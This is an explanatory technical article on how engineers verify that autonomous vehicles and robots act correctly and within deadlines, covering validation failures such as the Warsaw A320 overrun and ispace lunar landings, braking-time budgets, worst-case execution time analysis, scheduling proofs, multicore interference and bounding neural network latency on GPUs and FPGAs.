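# Verifying that autonomous systems act correctly and on time

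## What does it mean to guarantee that an autonomous system acts correctly and in time?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, drones, planetary landers and warehouse robots are examples. Engineers call such a system an agent and describe it as a loop: sensors measure the surroundings, software decides what to do, and actuators (motors, brakes, thrusters) carry out the decision. The action changes the machine's position or its surroundings, the sensors pick up the change, and the loop runs again, often ten or more times a second. The controller, the machine and its surroundings together form a *closed loop*. Much of the difficulty of verification arises because a small error or delay in one pass alters what the sensors measure in the next.

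Programmers write some of the decision-making software line by line, while other parts are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs such as camera pixels into outputs such as a steering angle, using a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers train it by running it on many examples and adjusting the values until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. Many vehicles divide decision-making into perception (working out what is around the vehicle) and planning (choosing a path). *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an end-to-end design, in which a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands.

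An agent can fail by choosing a wrong action or by choosing the right one too late. Two crashes on the Moon illustrate the difference. In April 2023, a lander from the Japanese company ispace slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but its software put the altitude at zero when the lander was still about 5 km above the ground. It sank slowly until the fuel ran out and then, the company believes, fell (ispace, 2023). In June 2025, the company's next lander hit the surface too fast because valid readings from its laser range finder arrived too late for it to slow down enough. ispace (2025) traced the fault to the range finder's hardware, not the guidance software.

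### Verification and validation

Before anyone can show that a system acts correctly, somebody has to write a specification that defines "correct" as a list of requirements, each containing the word "shall". *Verification* shows that the system meets the specification. *Validation* shows that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real mission. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that the product complies with each "shall" statement, and validation as showing that it fulfills its intended purpose in the intended environment. People confuse the two partly because engineers can use the same methods for both (test, analysis, inspection and demonstration).

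The braking logic of an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993 passes verification but fails validation. Spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing, must not open fully in flight, and neither must the thrust reversers. The A320's automatic systems kept both locked until the aircraft was on the ground. For the reversers, "on the ground" meant that the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. For the spoilers, a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides also counted.

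The crew expected wind shear, so they approached the very wet runway fast and banked slightly to the right. The right landing gear leg touched down 770 m past the start of the runway. The left leg followed nine seconds and 755 m later, and only then did the spoilers and reversers unlock. The pilots could not override the lock. According to the official accident report, in a transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the remaining runway was too short. The aircraft left it at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two people died. The logic did what its specification required, but the specification counted an aircraft rolling on one leg as airborne, although the investigators did not describe this in terms of verification and validation.

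The braking logic accounts for nine lost seconds, but it was not the only cause of the accident. The official report gave the crew's decisions as the probable cause. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report and found many necessary causes, including the condition of the runway surface and the embankment, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment.

NASA's *Product Validation* discusses systems that pass verification but fail validation. Its main remedy is a good early description of how and where people will use the system. For an autonomous vehicle, the central part of that description is the *operating domain*, the stated conditions of weather, terrain, traffic and speed in which the system has to work.

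A change of landing site before launch put the 2023 Moon lander's flight outside its domain. The company made the change after the critical design review of February 2021, and the new route crossed a crater rim about 3 km high. The lander's software contained a filter that discarded any altitude reading far from its own estimate, a sensible guard against a broken sensor. When the lander passed over the rim, its true altitude jumped, and the filter discarded correct readings from then on. The software had no provision for such a jump, as Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reported. The simulations did not catch the oversight because they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route.

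### How long a car has to react

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) whose sensors can make out a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead, and whose brakes take 6 m/s off its speed every second. With speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

That leaves 45 − 33.3 = 11.7 m. At 20 m/s the car covers 11.7 m in 0.58 s, and everything from the camera to the first bite of the brakes has to happen in that time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) splits the stopping distance in the same way, into a reaction distance and a braking distance. For any sight distance d, the longest delay L that still avoids a collision follows from vL + v²/2a = d:

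L = d/v − v/2a.

The budget shrinks quickly as speed rises, because higher speed reduces it through both terms. It is 1.75 s at 15 m/s but only 0.21 s at 22 m/s. Small overruns also matter. If the car at 20 m/s takes 0.70 s to react instead of 0.58 s, it is still moving at 5.3 m/s (about 19 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

Published figures suggest how a designer might divide up the 583 ms. For sensing, *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) gives 50–100 ms as the normal delay of a USB camera taking 30 frames a second. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) put the camera's delay at about 120 ms on a research car with remote steering. Some studies assume far less, such as *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), which allots sensing a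 fixed 5 ms out of a 100 ms control loop. That looks optimistic beside the other two figures. For perception and planning together, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWIFT* that their driving software took 109.9 ms per decision in simulated drives, with one graphics processor making the decision and another working in the background.

Actuation is the slow part. Provost and colleagues estimated about 270 ms between the arrival of a command and the movement of the steering. They could not measure this directly, and got it by subtracting the stages they could measure from the total, as they did for the camera. Steering is also a different mechanism from braking, so the figure can only stand in for a brake delay here. With those cautions, a possible division is:

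| Stage | Time | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (event to image in the computer) | 120 ms | 2.4 m |
| Perception | 110 ms | 2.2 m |
| Planning | 60 ms | 1.2 m |
| Actuation (command to braking) | 270 ms | 5.4 m |
| Reserve | 23 ms | 0.5 m |
| Total | 583 ms | 11.7 m |

The camera and the mechanical parts alone take up two thirds of the time budget, so a faster computer helps less than one might expect.

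Speed and accuracy also trade against each other. A network that works on higher-resolution images can pick out smaller cues, but it takes longer. In this example, each extra metre of detection distance allows 50 ms more processing time, so a perception system that detects the obstacle 2 m farther away can be up to 100 ms slower.

### Deadlines, and why average speed is the wrong measure

A *deadline* is the latest time at which an output is still useful or safe. The system must never miss a hard deadline, such as the car's 0.58 s. An output loses value gradually after a soft deadline. For example, a new route that arrives two seconds late is a little worse, but nobody gets hurt. Weakly hard deadlines fall between the two, and a system may miss them only up to a stated number of times in any run of consecutive jobs.

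Whether a system meets its deadlines depends on several durations that are easy to confuse. The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) of a piece of code is the longest it can take on given hardware when nothing else interrupts it. Engineers bound it by analysing the program, measuring its execution time, or both. The *response time* is the time from when a task is ready to start until it finishes, including any wait for other tasks. Suppose the perception software has a WCET of 80 ms, and more urgent tasks on the same processor can delay it by up to 30 ms in total. Its response time can then reach 110 ms, which is all the time the table allots to it.

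*End-to-end latency* is the time from a physical event to the vehicle's physical reaction, and it determines whether the car stops in time. It includes delays that no program causes. For example, if a pedestrian steps out just after a camera takes a frame, the camera doesn't record them until the next frame, up to 33 ms later at 30 frames a second.

A system that decides quickly may also be acting on old data. Wang and colleagues' software combines fresh camera images with a summary of the scene that a larger, slower network updates once a second. The summary is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses it. The fresh images compensate for much of this delay. When the researchers blocked them, the software's score in simulated drives fell by 10.8 points, from 80.3. On a separate planning test, the fresh images raised the score by 1.7 points when the summary was 1.0 second old and by 3.1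 points when it was 1.5 seconds old.

None of these durations is an average. Vardanega (2015), in *Real-Time Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes the computer scientist John Stankovic's remark of 1988 that "real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing", and adds that a low average response time is not sufficient. Measurements on a small robot car, in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), make the point well. Over 528 camera frames the median delay from image capture to motor command was 59.5 ms. One frame in twenty took longer than 118.7 ms, and the highest figure reported was 308.1 ms, five times the median. The car handled about eight frames a second, so a reaction at least twice as slow as the typical one came along every two or three seconds. (The neural network itself needed only 2.5 ms. Most of the delay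 arose in moving data around.)

Engineers call such rare long delays *tail latency*. For the braking car, a computer that always takes 160 ms for perception and planning is a better choice than one that usually takes 60 ms but needs 400 ms once in a thousand decisions. The second is much faster on average, but at ten decisions a second it overruns the 170 ms in the table about every hundred seconds, and the 23 ms reserve is far too small to cover the difference.

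The table has the same weakness, since its sensing and actuation entries are based on averages. In tests by Provost and colleagues on a 5G network, the middle half of the delays from remote steering wheel to car spanned 49 ms, more than twice the reserve. Some of that variation comes from the network and would disappear in a car that drives itself, but a real budget would still need the longest delay for each stage.

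### What a guarantee contains

Requirements on an autonomous vehicle can conflict. A parked car satisfies the safety requirement "never hit anything" but fails the mission-performance requirement "reach the target within ten minutes." If the target is 10 km away, the example car arrives in 8 minutes 20 seconds at a steady 20 m/s. Slowing to 15 m/s triples its time to react but makes it more than a minute late. A guarantee about one requirement is therefore of little use without knowing how the designers handled the other. Designers commonly treat safety as binding and accept a lower standard of proof for performance.

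Guarantees also vary in strength. Some bounds always hold, such as a response time that never exceeds 110 ms. Others hold with a stated probability, and it matters a great deal what that probability refers to. If a vehicle makes ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per decision amounts to one failure in about 28 hours of driving.

To establish a bound that always holds, engineers need a *sound* analysis, one that never declares an unsafe system safe as long as its model is right. Sound analyses usually produce false alarms. Suppose the software that has to finish within 170 ms never needs more than 150 ms. A sound analysis that cannot follow every detail of the processor may only be able to establish a bound of 200 ms, so the engineers have to reject a program that would always meet its deadline. Testing can make the opposite mistake. If the true worst case is 190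 ms but the tests record nothing above 140 ms, the program passes even though it can miss its deadline.

The proviso about the model applies to every guarantee, so engineers state their assumptions as part of the result. A guarantee has the general form *under assumptions A, property P holds by time T, with certainty or with probability p.* For the car, the assumptions A are that the obstacle is stationary, the speed is at most 20 m/s, the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², the sensors detect the obstacle at 45 m or more, and the end-to-end latency never exceeds 0.58 s. P is the property that the car stops without touching the obstacle. T is 3.9 s after detection, made up of 0.58 s to react and 3.33 s to brake. If all the assumptions in A are true, it follows by arithmetic that P holds with certainty.

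If the sensors detect only 999 obstacles in 1,000 at that range, the same argument gives a probability of at least 0.999 for each obstacle the car meets. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², A is false. The car then needs 50 m for braking alone, so it can't stop within 45 m, however fast its computer is.

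## How do engineers prove that ordinary software meets its deadlines?

The braking car's time budget allots perception 110 ms, made up of a WCET of 80 ms and up to 30 ms of waiting for more urgent tasks. Engineers first bound the WCET of each task, then calculate how much the tasks can delay one another. The second step is a proof with fairly simple arithmetic. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, even for hand-written code on an ordinary processor, without the added complications of neural networks and graphics processors.

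No tool can bound the running time of every program, because that would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no general method can solve. Real-time programmers avoid it by limiting how often each loop can repeat and by either banning recursion (functions that call themselves) or limiting its depth.

### Bounding a task without running it

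*The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) describes how a static analysis tool derives a bound on execution time from the finished machine code. The tool divides the code into blocks of instructions that always run straight through, and builds a *control-flow graph* showing which blocks can follow which. It then calculates the range of values each variable can take. From these ranges it can often work out how many times a loop can repeat and which routes through the graph are impossible. Where the tool can't find a limit for a loop, the programmer has to supply one.

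Next, the tool must find the longest time each block can take. On early processors, engineers could look up each instruction in the manual and add up the times. On a modern processor, the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what the processor did just before. One major reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions. The processor gets an item quickly if it is in the cache (a hit), but otherwise (a miss) has to fetch it from the much slower main memory. The tool therefore works out which items must be in the cache at each point, whichever route the program took. It counts those as certain hits and everything else as a possible miss. It uses a similar model for the pipeline, which lets the processor work on several instructions at once.

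The last step is to find the longest path. Listing all the paths is impractical because each branch can double their number, so many tools solve an optimisation problem instead. If block i takes at most tᵢ and runs xᵢ times, the bound is the largest possible value of Σ xᵢtᵢ, given that the program enters each block as often as it leaves it and that no loop exceeds its limit.

Suppose a routine takes 10 µs to start and then processes up to 500 radar echoes, spending at most 21 µs on each echo from a nearby object and 6 µs on each echo from a distant one. The bound is 10 + 500 × 21 = 10,510 µs. If the programmer tells the tool that at most 100 echoes can come from nearby objects, the bound drops to 10 + 100 × 21 + 400 × 6 = 4,510 µs. But if a crowded street produces 150 nearby echoes, the routine can take 5,260 µs, which exceeds the tighter bound.

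Static analysis is therefore sound only if the programmer's statements and the hardware model are right. The model is harder to check because, as Wilhelm and colleagues point out, chip makers generally don't disclose enough about their designs for anyone to validate it. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with measurements, but like other testing, this can reveal errors without proving that there are none.

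Loops can make a sound bound much higher than the true time. Suppose a loop runs 100 times, and the first pass takes twice as long as each later one because it fills the cache. A tool that assumes every pass takes as long as the first will give a bound nearly double the true time. Analysing the first pass separately fixes this case, but it adds work for the tool.

A provable limit on a program's work can be far higher than the work it does in practice, as a recent case from driving software shows. Autoware, an open-source driving system, locates the car by matching laser scans of its surroundings against a map ten times a second. Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, rewrote the matching routine in the programming language Rust with fixed limits on everything that determines its workload: 2,000 points per scan, 64 map cells per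 point and 31 passes. Multiplied together, these allow at most 3,968,000 evaluations of the central formula, and Takano constructed an input that needs exactly that many. But for the searches that find the map cells, the same method gives a limit of 25.9 billion steps, while the most demanding test input needed 12.2 million. A time bound based on all 25.9 billion steps would be useless, and Takano does not claim a hard bound on time.

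### When a faster step makes the program slower

On many powerful processors, assuming the worst at every uncertain step, for example by treating every possible cache miss as a miss, doesn't guarantee a safe estimate of the longest running time. The reason is *timing anomalies*, in which a delay at one step shortens the whole run. Wilhelm and colleagues describe one on the Motorola ColdFire 5307. When this processor reaches a branch and doesn't yet have the result of the test, it predicts the outcome and starts fetching instructions along the predicted route. If the prediction is wrong, it has to discard those instructions, which have already pushed useful ones out of the cache. A cache miss just before the branch can delay the processor long enough to prevent the wrong prediction, and this delay is shorter than the one the wrong prediction would have caused.

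Anomalies also arise when instructions compete for the same part of the processor. Suppose one arithmetic unit has to carry out two operations, B and C, that take three cycles each. B needs the result of a memory load, and C becomes ready at cycle 2. A final three-cycle operation, D, runs on another unit and needs the result of C. If the load takes one cycle, B starts first, C runs from cycle 4 to 7, and D finishes at cycle 10. If the load takes three cycles, C starts first, and everything finishes by cycle 8.

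On such a processor, a static analysis tool has to follow both possibilities wherever it can't determine whether a memory access will hit or miss the cache, which can produce a very large number of cases. Testing is even harder, because testers can't put the processor in its worst starting state before a measurement when nobody knows which state that is. Some simpler processors, such as the NEC V850E, have no timing anomalies, which is a good reason to choose one for a critical task if it is fast enough.

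### Measuring, and adding a margin

When Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed the field, the common industrial method was to run the task on many test inputs, record the longest time and add a safety margin. A customary margin is 20%, chosen mainly because it has worked before. With that margin, the method assumes that the true worst case is at most 20% longer than the longest recorded time, but it does not check this.

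Takano's measurements of the original C++ scan matcher illustrate the risk. In a replay of 501 scans from a drive through Istanbul, with deliberately poor starting guesses of the car's position, the routine took up to 133.3 ms, although a new scan arrives every 100 ms. Takano then ran the slowest scan a hundred times under each of two conditions, using the same computer, program and clock speed. Under the operating system's normal scheduling, it took at most 132.9 ms. On a processor core reserved for it, which would be expected to make it faster, it took up to 166.6 ms, and Takano could not identify the cause. Adding a 20% margin to 132.9 ms would have given a limit of 159 ms, which the same program exceeded on the same input.

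A deliberate search produced an even slower scan, which took 193 ms while obeying the shipped software's settings and input limits. Inputs that departed from those settings took up to 988 ms. Takano doesn't claim that either time is the worst possible.

Hybrid methods reduce the risk of missing a slow path. Engineers measure each block of code separately, and a tool adds up the longest measured times to find the slowest path through the program, even if no test followed it. The estimate may still be too low, because the tests measure each block from only some of the states the processor can be in.

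### Estimating delays too rare to measure

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a more principled margin. Engineers choose a high threshold u, look only at the running times above it, and fit a standard curve to them:

P(time > u + x) = p × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here p is the share of measurements above u, σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the running time has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes p × e^(−x/σ), and the probability of a delay falls quickly as the delay gets longer. If ξ is positive, the probability falls slowly. The fitted curve gives a *probabilistic WCET*, such as the time that the task exceeds in one run out of a billion. For a task that runs ten times a second, a billion runs take about three years.

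The answer depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 5% of the measurements lie above u, and σ is 1 ms. The one-in-a-billion time is then u + 8.3 ms if ξ = −0.1, u + 17.7 ms if ξ = 0, and u + 48.9 ms if ξ = 0.1. With 3,000 measurements, only 150 lie above u, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.08 and an analyst could hardly tell the three cases apart. Some analysts avoid this difficulty by assuming one type of tail in advance. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites earlier experiments on a processor with a randomised cache in which all three types occurred, so assuming a single type could give unsafe estimates.

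The standard form of the theory also assumes that the measurements are independent and that test conditions represent real operation. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) cautions that execution times tend to follow a well-behaved distribution along a single path through the code, but not when times from different paths are mixed. If the tests never trigger a slow error-handling routine, the tail of the measured distribution won't reflect its running time, and curve fitting can't recover it.

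Two studies from 2026 treat such estimates differently. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system that works out how people are standing or moving. Its designers set each time limit at the 99.9th percentile of the measurements plus 5%, then fitted tails to 10,000 running times for each operating profile. The fitted one-in-a-million times were 0.4 to 1.3 ms above the limits, so by this test the 5% margin was slightly too small. All the fitted values of ξ were negative, which is consistent with a program with bounded loops. The designers say that measurement supports their limits well but does not prove them.

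Takano fitted the same kind of curve but declined to report any extrapolated probability. The correlation between nearby measurements reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent measurements, and one of the 18 fits failed a check against the data. Takano writes that "plausible-looking fits do not override failed assumptions." That seems the right standard for a safety argument, and it means the method will sometimes yield no number.

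### Several tasks on one processor

Once engineers have a WCET for every task, they can check whether the tasks all meet their deadlines when they share a processor. Commonly, each task has a fixed priority, and a task that becomes ready immediately interrupts (pre-empts) any lower-priority task that is running. Suppose task i has a WCET of Cᵢ and starts a new run every Tᵢ, and each run must finish by the time the next one starts.

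In 1973, Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved three results about this arrangement. A task takes longest to respond when it becomes ready at the same moment as all the more urgent tasks, so engineers need to check only that case. The best fixed order gives tasks with shorter periods higher priority. And with this order, n tasks always meet their deadlines if their total *utilisation*, the share of processor time they need, satisfies

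C₁/T₁ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

The right-hand side is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and falls toward 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that the tasks are periodic and don't wait for one another.

Consider three tasks on a small vehicle:

| Task | C (ms) | T (ms) | C/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering control | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Position estimate | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Path planning | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |

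The total is 0.83, above the three-task limit of 0.78. The tasks may still meet their deadlines, because the test is sufficient but not necessary. Passing it proves that a set of tasks will meet its deadlines, but some sets that fail it will meet theirs too.

A more exact test calculates each task's response time. While planning waits and runs for a total time R, steering can start ⌈R/4⌉ times, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the position estimate ⌈R/6⌉ times. In general,

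R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ,

with the sum over all higher-priority tasks j. R appears on both sides, so Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, solve the equation by repetition: insert a first guess on the right, calculate R, insert the result, and stop when it no longer changes. For planning, starting from its own 3 ms:

- R = 3 gives 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6
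- R = 6 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7
- R = 7 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9
- R = 9 gives 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10
- R = 10 gives 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10

Planning always finishes within 10 ms, so it meets its 12 ms deadline. The same calculation shows that steering finishes within 1 ms and the position estimate within 3 ms. All three tasks meet their deadlines, although the utilisation test could not show this.

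An alternative to fixed priorities is *earliest deadline first*, where the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline. Davis (2013) notes in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling for Hard Real-Time Uniprocessor Systems* that Liu and Layland also proved that this rule meets every deadline as long as total utilisation is at most 1. The three tasks pass that test immediately.

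Tasks that share data sometimes have to wait for one another. If planning locks data that the position estimate needs, the position estimate has to wait for a less urgent task. Without precautions, a medium-priority task can then interrupt planning and prolong the wait indefinitely. This kind of fault made the Mars Pathfinder lander's computer reset repeatedly. Engineers fixed it by changing a setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the task it is delaying. Audsley and colleagues use a stricter locking rule that limits the wait to a single locked section, and they add the longest such wait to C in the recurrence. In the example, the position estimate still meets its 6 ms deadline if planning holds the lock for no more than 2 ms.

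A late message to one task can make another task miss its deadline. Audsley and colleagues describe an urgent task that needs 3 ms of every 12 ms but may have to wait up to 4 ms for a message from another processor. A second task needs 6 ms and has a deadline of 10 ms. The simple recurrence gives the second task a response time of 9 ms. But if one message arrives 4 ms late and the next arrives on time, the urgent task starts twice only 8 ms apart, and the second task takes 12 ms and misses its deadline. To account for this, engineers replace ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ with ⌈(R + Jⱼ)/Tⱼ⌉, where Jⱼ is the longest delay before task j can start.

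Scheduling proofs can contain mistakes too. Davis mentions that researchers had to correct a published analysis of tasks that can't interrupt one another, partly because it was too optimistic.

### What one wrong running time does to the proof

The recurrence takes every C as given. In the example, planning has 2 ms to spare, but steering runs three times while planning waits and runs, so an error in steering's WCET counts three times. Planning still meets its deadline if its own C is 5 ms instead of 3 ms, but can miss it if steering takes 1.7 ms instead of 1 ms.

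Now suppose steering really needs 2 ms. The recurrence for planning then runs 3, 7, 11, 13, passing the deadline of 12. The planning code has not changed and its own WCET is still correct, but planning misses its deadline because steering's WCET was measured too low.

An overrun can also delay other tasks by more than its own length. Audsley and colleagues give an example in which the least urgent of three tasks finishes after 8 clock ticks. If the most urgent task runs for two extra ticks, the least urgent one finishes after 12 ticks rather than 10, because the overrun keeps it waiting long enough for the middle task to start again, which adds another two ticks.

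Replacing each C with a probability distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because some classical theorems then need new proofs. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) gives the rule about simultaneous starts as an example of a result that doesn't carry over directly.

Even a correct C can be too small for the recurrence, because an interrupting task can push the interrupted task's data out of the cache, and reloading it takes time. Davis reviews methods for calculating this extra delay, which engineers have to add unless they can show it is negligible.

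### Processor cores that share memory

Most high-performance processors now contain several cores that run separate tasks at the same time. The cores usually share a cache, a route to main memory (the bus) and the memory itself, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another without interrupting it. The recurrence for a single processor has no term for this slowdown. The aviation guidance on multicore processors calls the shared parts *interference channels*.

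*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) maps these channels on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small four-core computer. It identifies the shared cache, bus and main memory, as expected, but also each core's private cache. On this chip, everything in a private cache must also be in the shared cache, so when one core's data pushes an item out of the shared cache, another core can lose that item from its private cache.

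Takano measured this effect by running the scan matcher beside a second program that put heavy load on one shared resource at a time. The longest running time rose by at most 7.3% for the C++ version and 3.0% for the Rust version. If each C grew by 7.3%, the three vehicle tasks above would still meet their deadlines, and planning would finish after 10.7 ms. They can tolerate a uniform slowdown of up to 20%.

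But Takano presents the 7.3% as an observation, not an upper limit, and several cores competing for several resources at once could have a larger effect. In a replay of the whole drive with the complete localisation system running, the C++ matcher typically took about 18 ms. It exceeded 100 ms on only three or four of the 34,375 scans in each run, always while a recovery routine was competing with it. The longest scan took 155.9 ms. The recovery routine ran at difficult points on the route, so harder scans may account for part of the delay.

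Engineers can try to include interference in the WCET itself. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) calculates how much one program can add to another's bound through the shared cache. The resulting bound depends on which programs run on the other cores, so updating one of those programs can invalidate it.

The alternative is to keep the tasks apart. A fixed timetable can separate them in time by setting in advance when each task runs. Davis notes that many safety-critical systems, including aircraft flight controls, still use one. If the timetable keeps the other cores idle while a critical task runs, the task's WCET in isolation remains valid, but the other cores' processing time is wasted.

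Khelassi and colleagues propose a less drastic version. They estimate how much the tasks in each pair slow each other down, and have the operating system freeze tasks so that the worst pairs never run together. Some of the estimates come from a neural network with 72% accuracy. In tests on matrix multiplication it never underestimated the slowdown, which is encouraging, but the tests don't prove an upper bound on the slowdown.

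Applications that share a core can also each have a reserved share of its time. An application then can't use up another's time, even if one of its tasks overruns. Davis and Burns, in *Hierarchical Fixed Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, derive an exact response-time test for this arrangement. But tasks wait longer. Suppose an application gets the first 3 ms of every 6 ms. A task that needs 3 ms and becomes ready just as the slot ends takes 6 ms to finish, and one that needs 4 ms takes 10 ms.

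Separation in memory gives each core its own part of the shared cache and its own region of main memory, so that one core can't push out another's data. Each task then has less cache and probably more misses, so engineers have to recalculate its WCET. On the Raspberry Pi 4, all four cores would still share one bus, so engineers would also have to limit each core's traffic on it or go back to keeping the tasks that use it most from running at the same time.

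## Can the running time of a neural network be bounded?

The WCET of a neural network seems easy to bound with the methods used for ordinary code. Much of the difficulty with ordinary code comes from loops of unknown length and branches that depend on the data, and a standard (*dense*) network has neither. Suppose one layer turns 1,000 input values into 500 outputs, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer always does 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 multiplications, whether the camera shows an empty road or a crowd. The network is a fixed sequence of such layers, so its workload is the same for every image.

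A neural network's running time still varies, mainly because of the hardware. Most large networks run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. A program on the main processor, called the host, divides the network into *kernels*, small programs that each use many of these units at once. A network can have hundreds of kernels, and the host normally has to start them again for every new image.

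### Why equal work takes unequal time

A static analysis needs a model of the hardware, and GPU makers publish too little to build one. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, had to work out by experiment how NVIDIA's GPUs share their time between programs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* that even within one program, users can't predict the order in which the GPU will run kernels that are ready at the same time.

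The host also adds delays. It usually runs Linux, where interrupts and other programs can hold up the program that submits kernels to the GPU. Data also has to travel between the host and the GPU, and *RTGPU* (2025) lists these transfers as a major source of unpredictable delay because an urgent task can't interrupt a transfer already under way.

Chips also slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two networks side by side on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. As the computer approached its 20 W power limit, its GPU clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum speed. At half speed, a calculation limited by arithmetic speed takes twice as long.

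Competition for processor time and memory can be even worse. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran the same image classifier on the main processor and on the GPU of one Jetson while other programs kept the computer busy. On the main processor, the average time rose from 14.5 to 104 ms, and one run in a hundred took more than 165 ms, although a new image arrived every 100 ms. On the GPU, 99% of runs finished within 10.9 ms. The two versions used different software and number formats, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference. The outputs stayed stable on both, so the main-processor version would have passed an accuracy test despite running late.

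### FALCON: what one team managed to bound

In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) tried to build a driving network with a timing guarantee. The network turns images from six cameras into an *occupancy map*, a 3D grid that marks each cell around the car as free or occupied. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular job, so they could count exactly how many clock cycles some operations take.

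They first compared hardware by running ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100,000 frames. Every frame contained the same data, so any variation came from the platform:

| Hardware | Longest time ÷ median |
|---|---|
| FPGA board, one ResNet-50 run per frame | under 1.5 |
| FPGA board, six runs per frame | up to 2.0 |
| RTX 4090 (consumer GPU), otherwise idle | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX, worst run | 4.4 |
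| NVIDIA L4 (datacentre GPU), worst run | 23.6 |

The comparison favours the FPGA because it had no other work to do, whereas the L4 was part of a shared computer cluster. The platforms also used different number formats. The researchers acknowledge that a GPU configured for real-time work would make a fairer comparison. The Jetson's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 4.4, depending on its power setting and the run, so a short test could easily have missed the slow cases.

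Some of the variation in the FPGA's running time came from its host computer. Giving the host program real-time priority made the longest time 3.6 to 4.1 times the median. Reserving processor cores for the program brought the ratio down to 1.08, even with other programs running. But Takano's scan matcher ran more slowly on a reserved core, so engineers evidently have to measure the effect of such settings on their own system.

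Running time also depends on the network's design. Many recent occupancy networks are *sparse*, meaning that they save work by skipping empty space. Que and colleagues tested two of them on a shared datacentre GPU. OPUS always processes the same number of candidate points, and its running time had a standard deviation of 1.1% of the mean. SparseOcc, which adjusts its work to the image, had a standard deviation of 27.5%, and its slowest frame took 2.75 times the median. Neither the number of objects nor the number of occupied cells predicted which frames would be slow, so a test set of crowded scenes might not include the worst case. Timing can also vary when the workload is fixed. The running time of FlashOcc, a dense network with a fixed workload, varied by 12.6% on the same GPU.

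The team chose FlashOcc for the FPGA. A ready-made accelerator on the chip runs most of it, but can't perform two of the operations. One, the gather, moves features from the camera images onto a map seen from above, and the other enlarges that map. Both normally involve irregular memory access. But the cameras sit at fixed positions on the car, so the team could calculate all the addresses in advance and build circuits that always take the same number of steps. Each enlargement takes 688,023 clock cycles, or 3.44 ms at 200 MHz. It runs twice per frame and the gather takes 4.7 ms, so the total is

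4.7 + 2 × 3.44 = 11.6 ms.

Que and colleagues bounded only those 11.6 ms of the running time by analysis. They measured the rest, including the time these two operations spend waiting for memory. With that wait included, the gather typically took 52.5 ms, and up to 88.7 ms when other programs saturated the memory. The complete network takes about 1.3 s per frame, so the bound covers less than 1% of that time.

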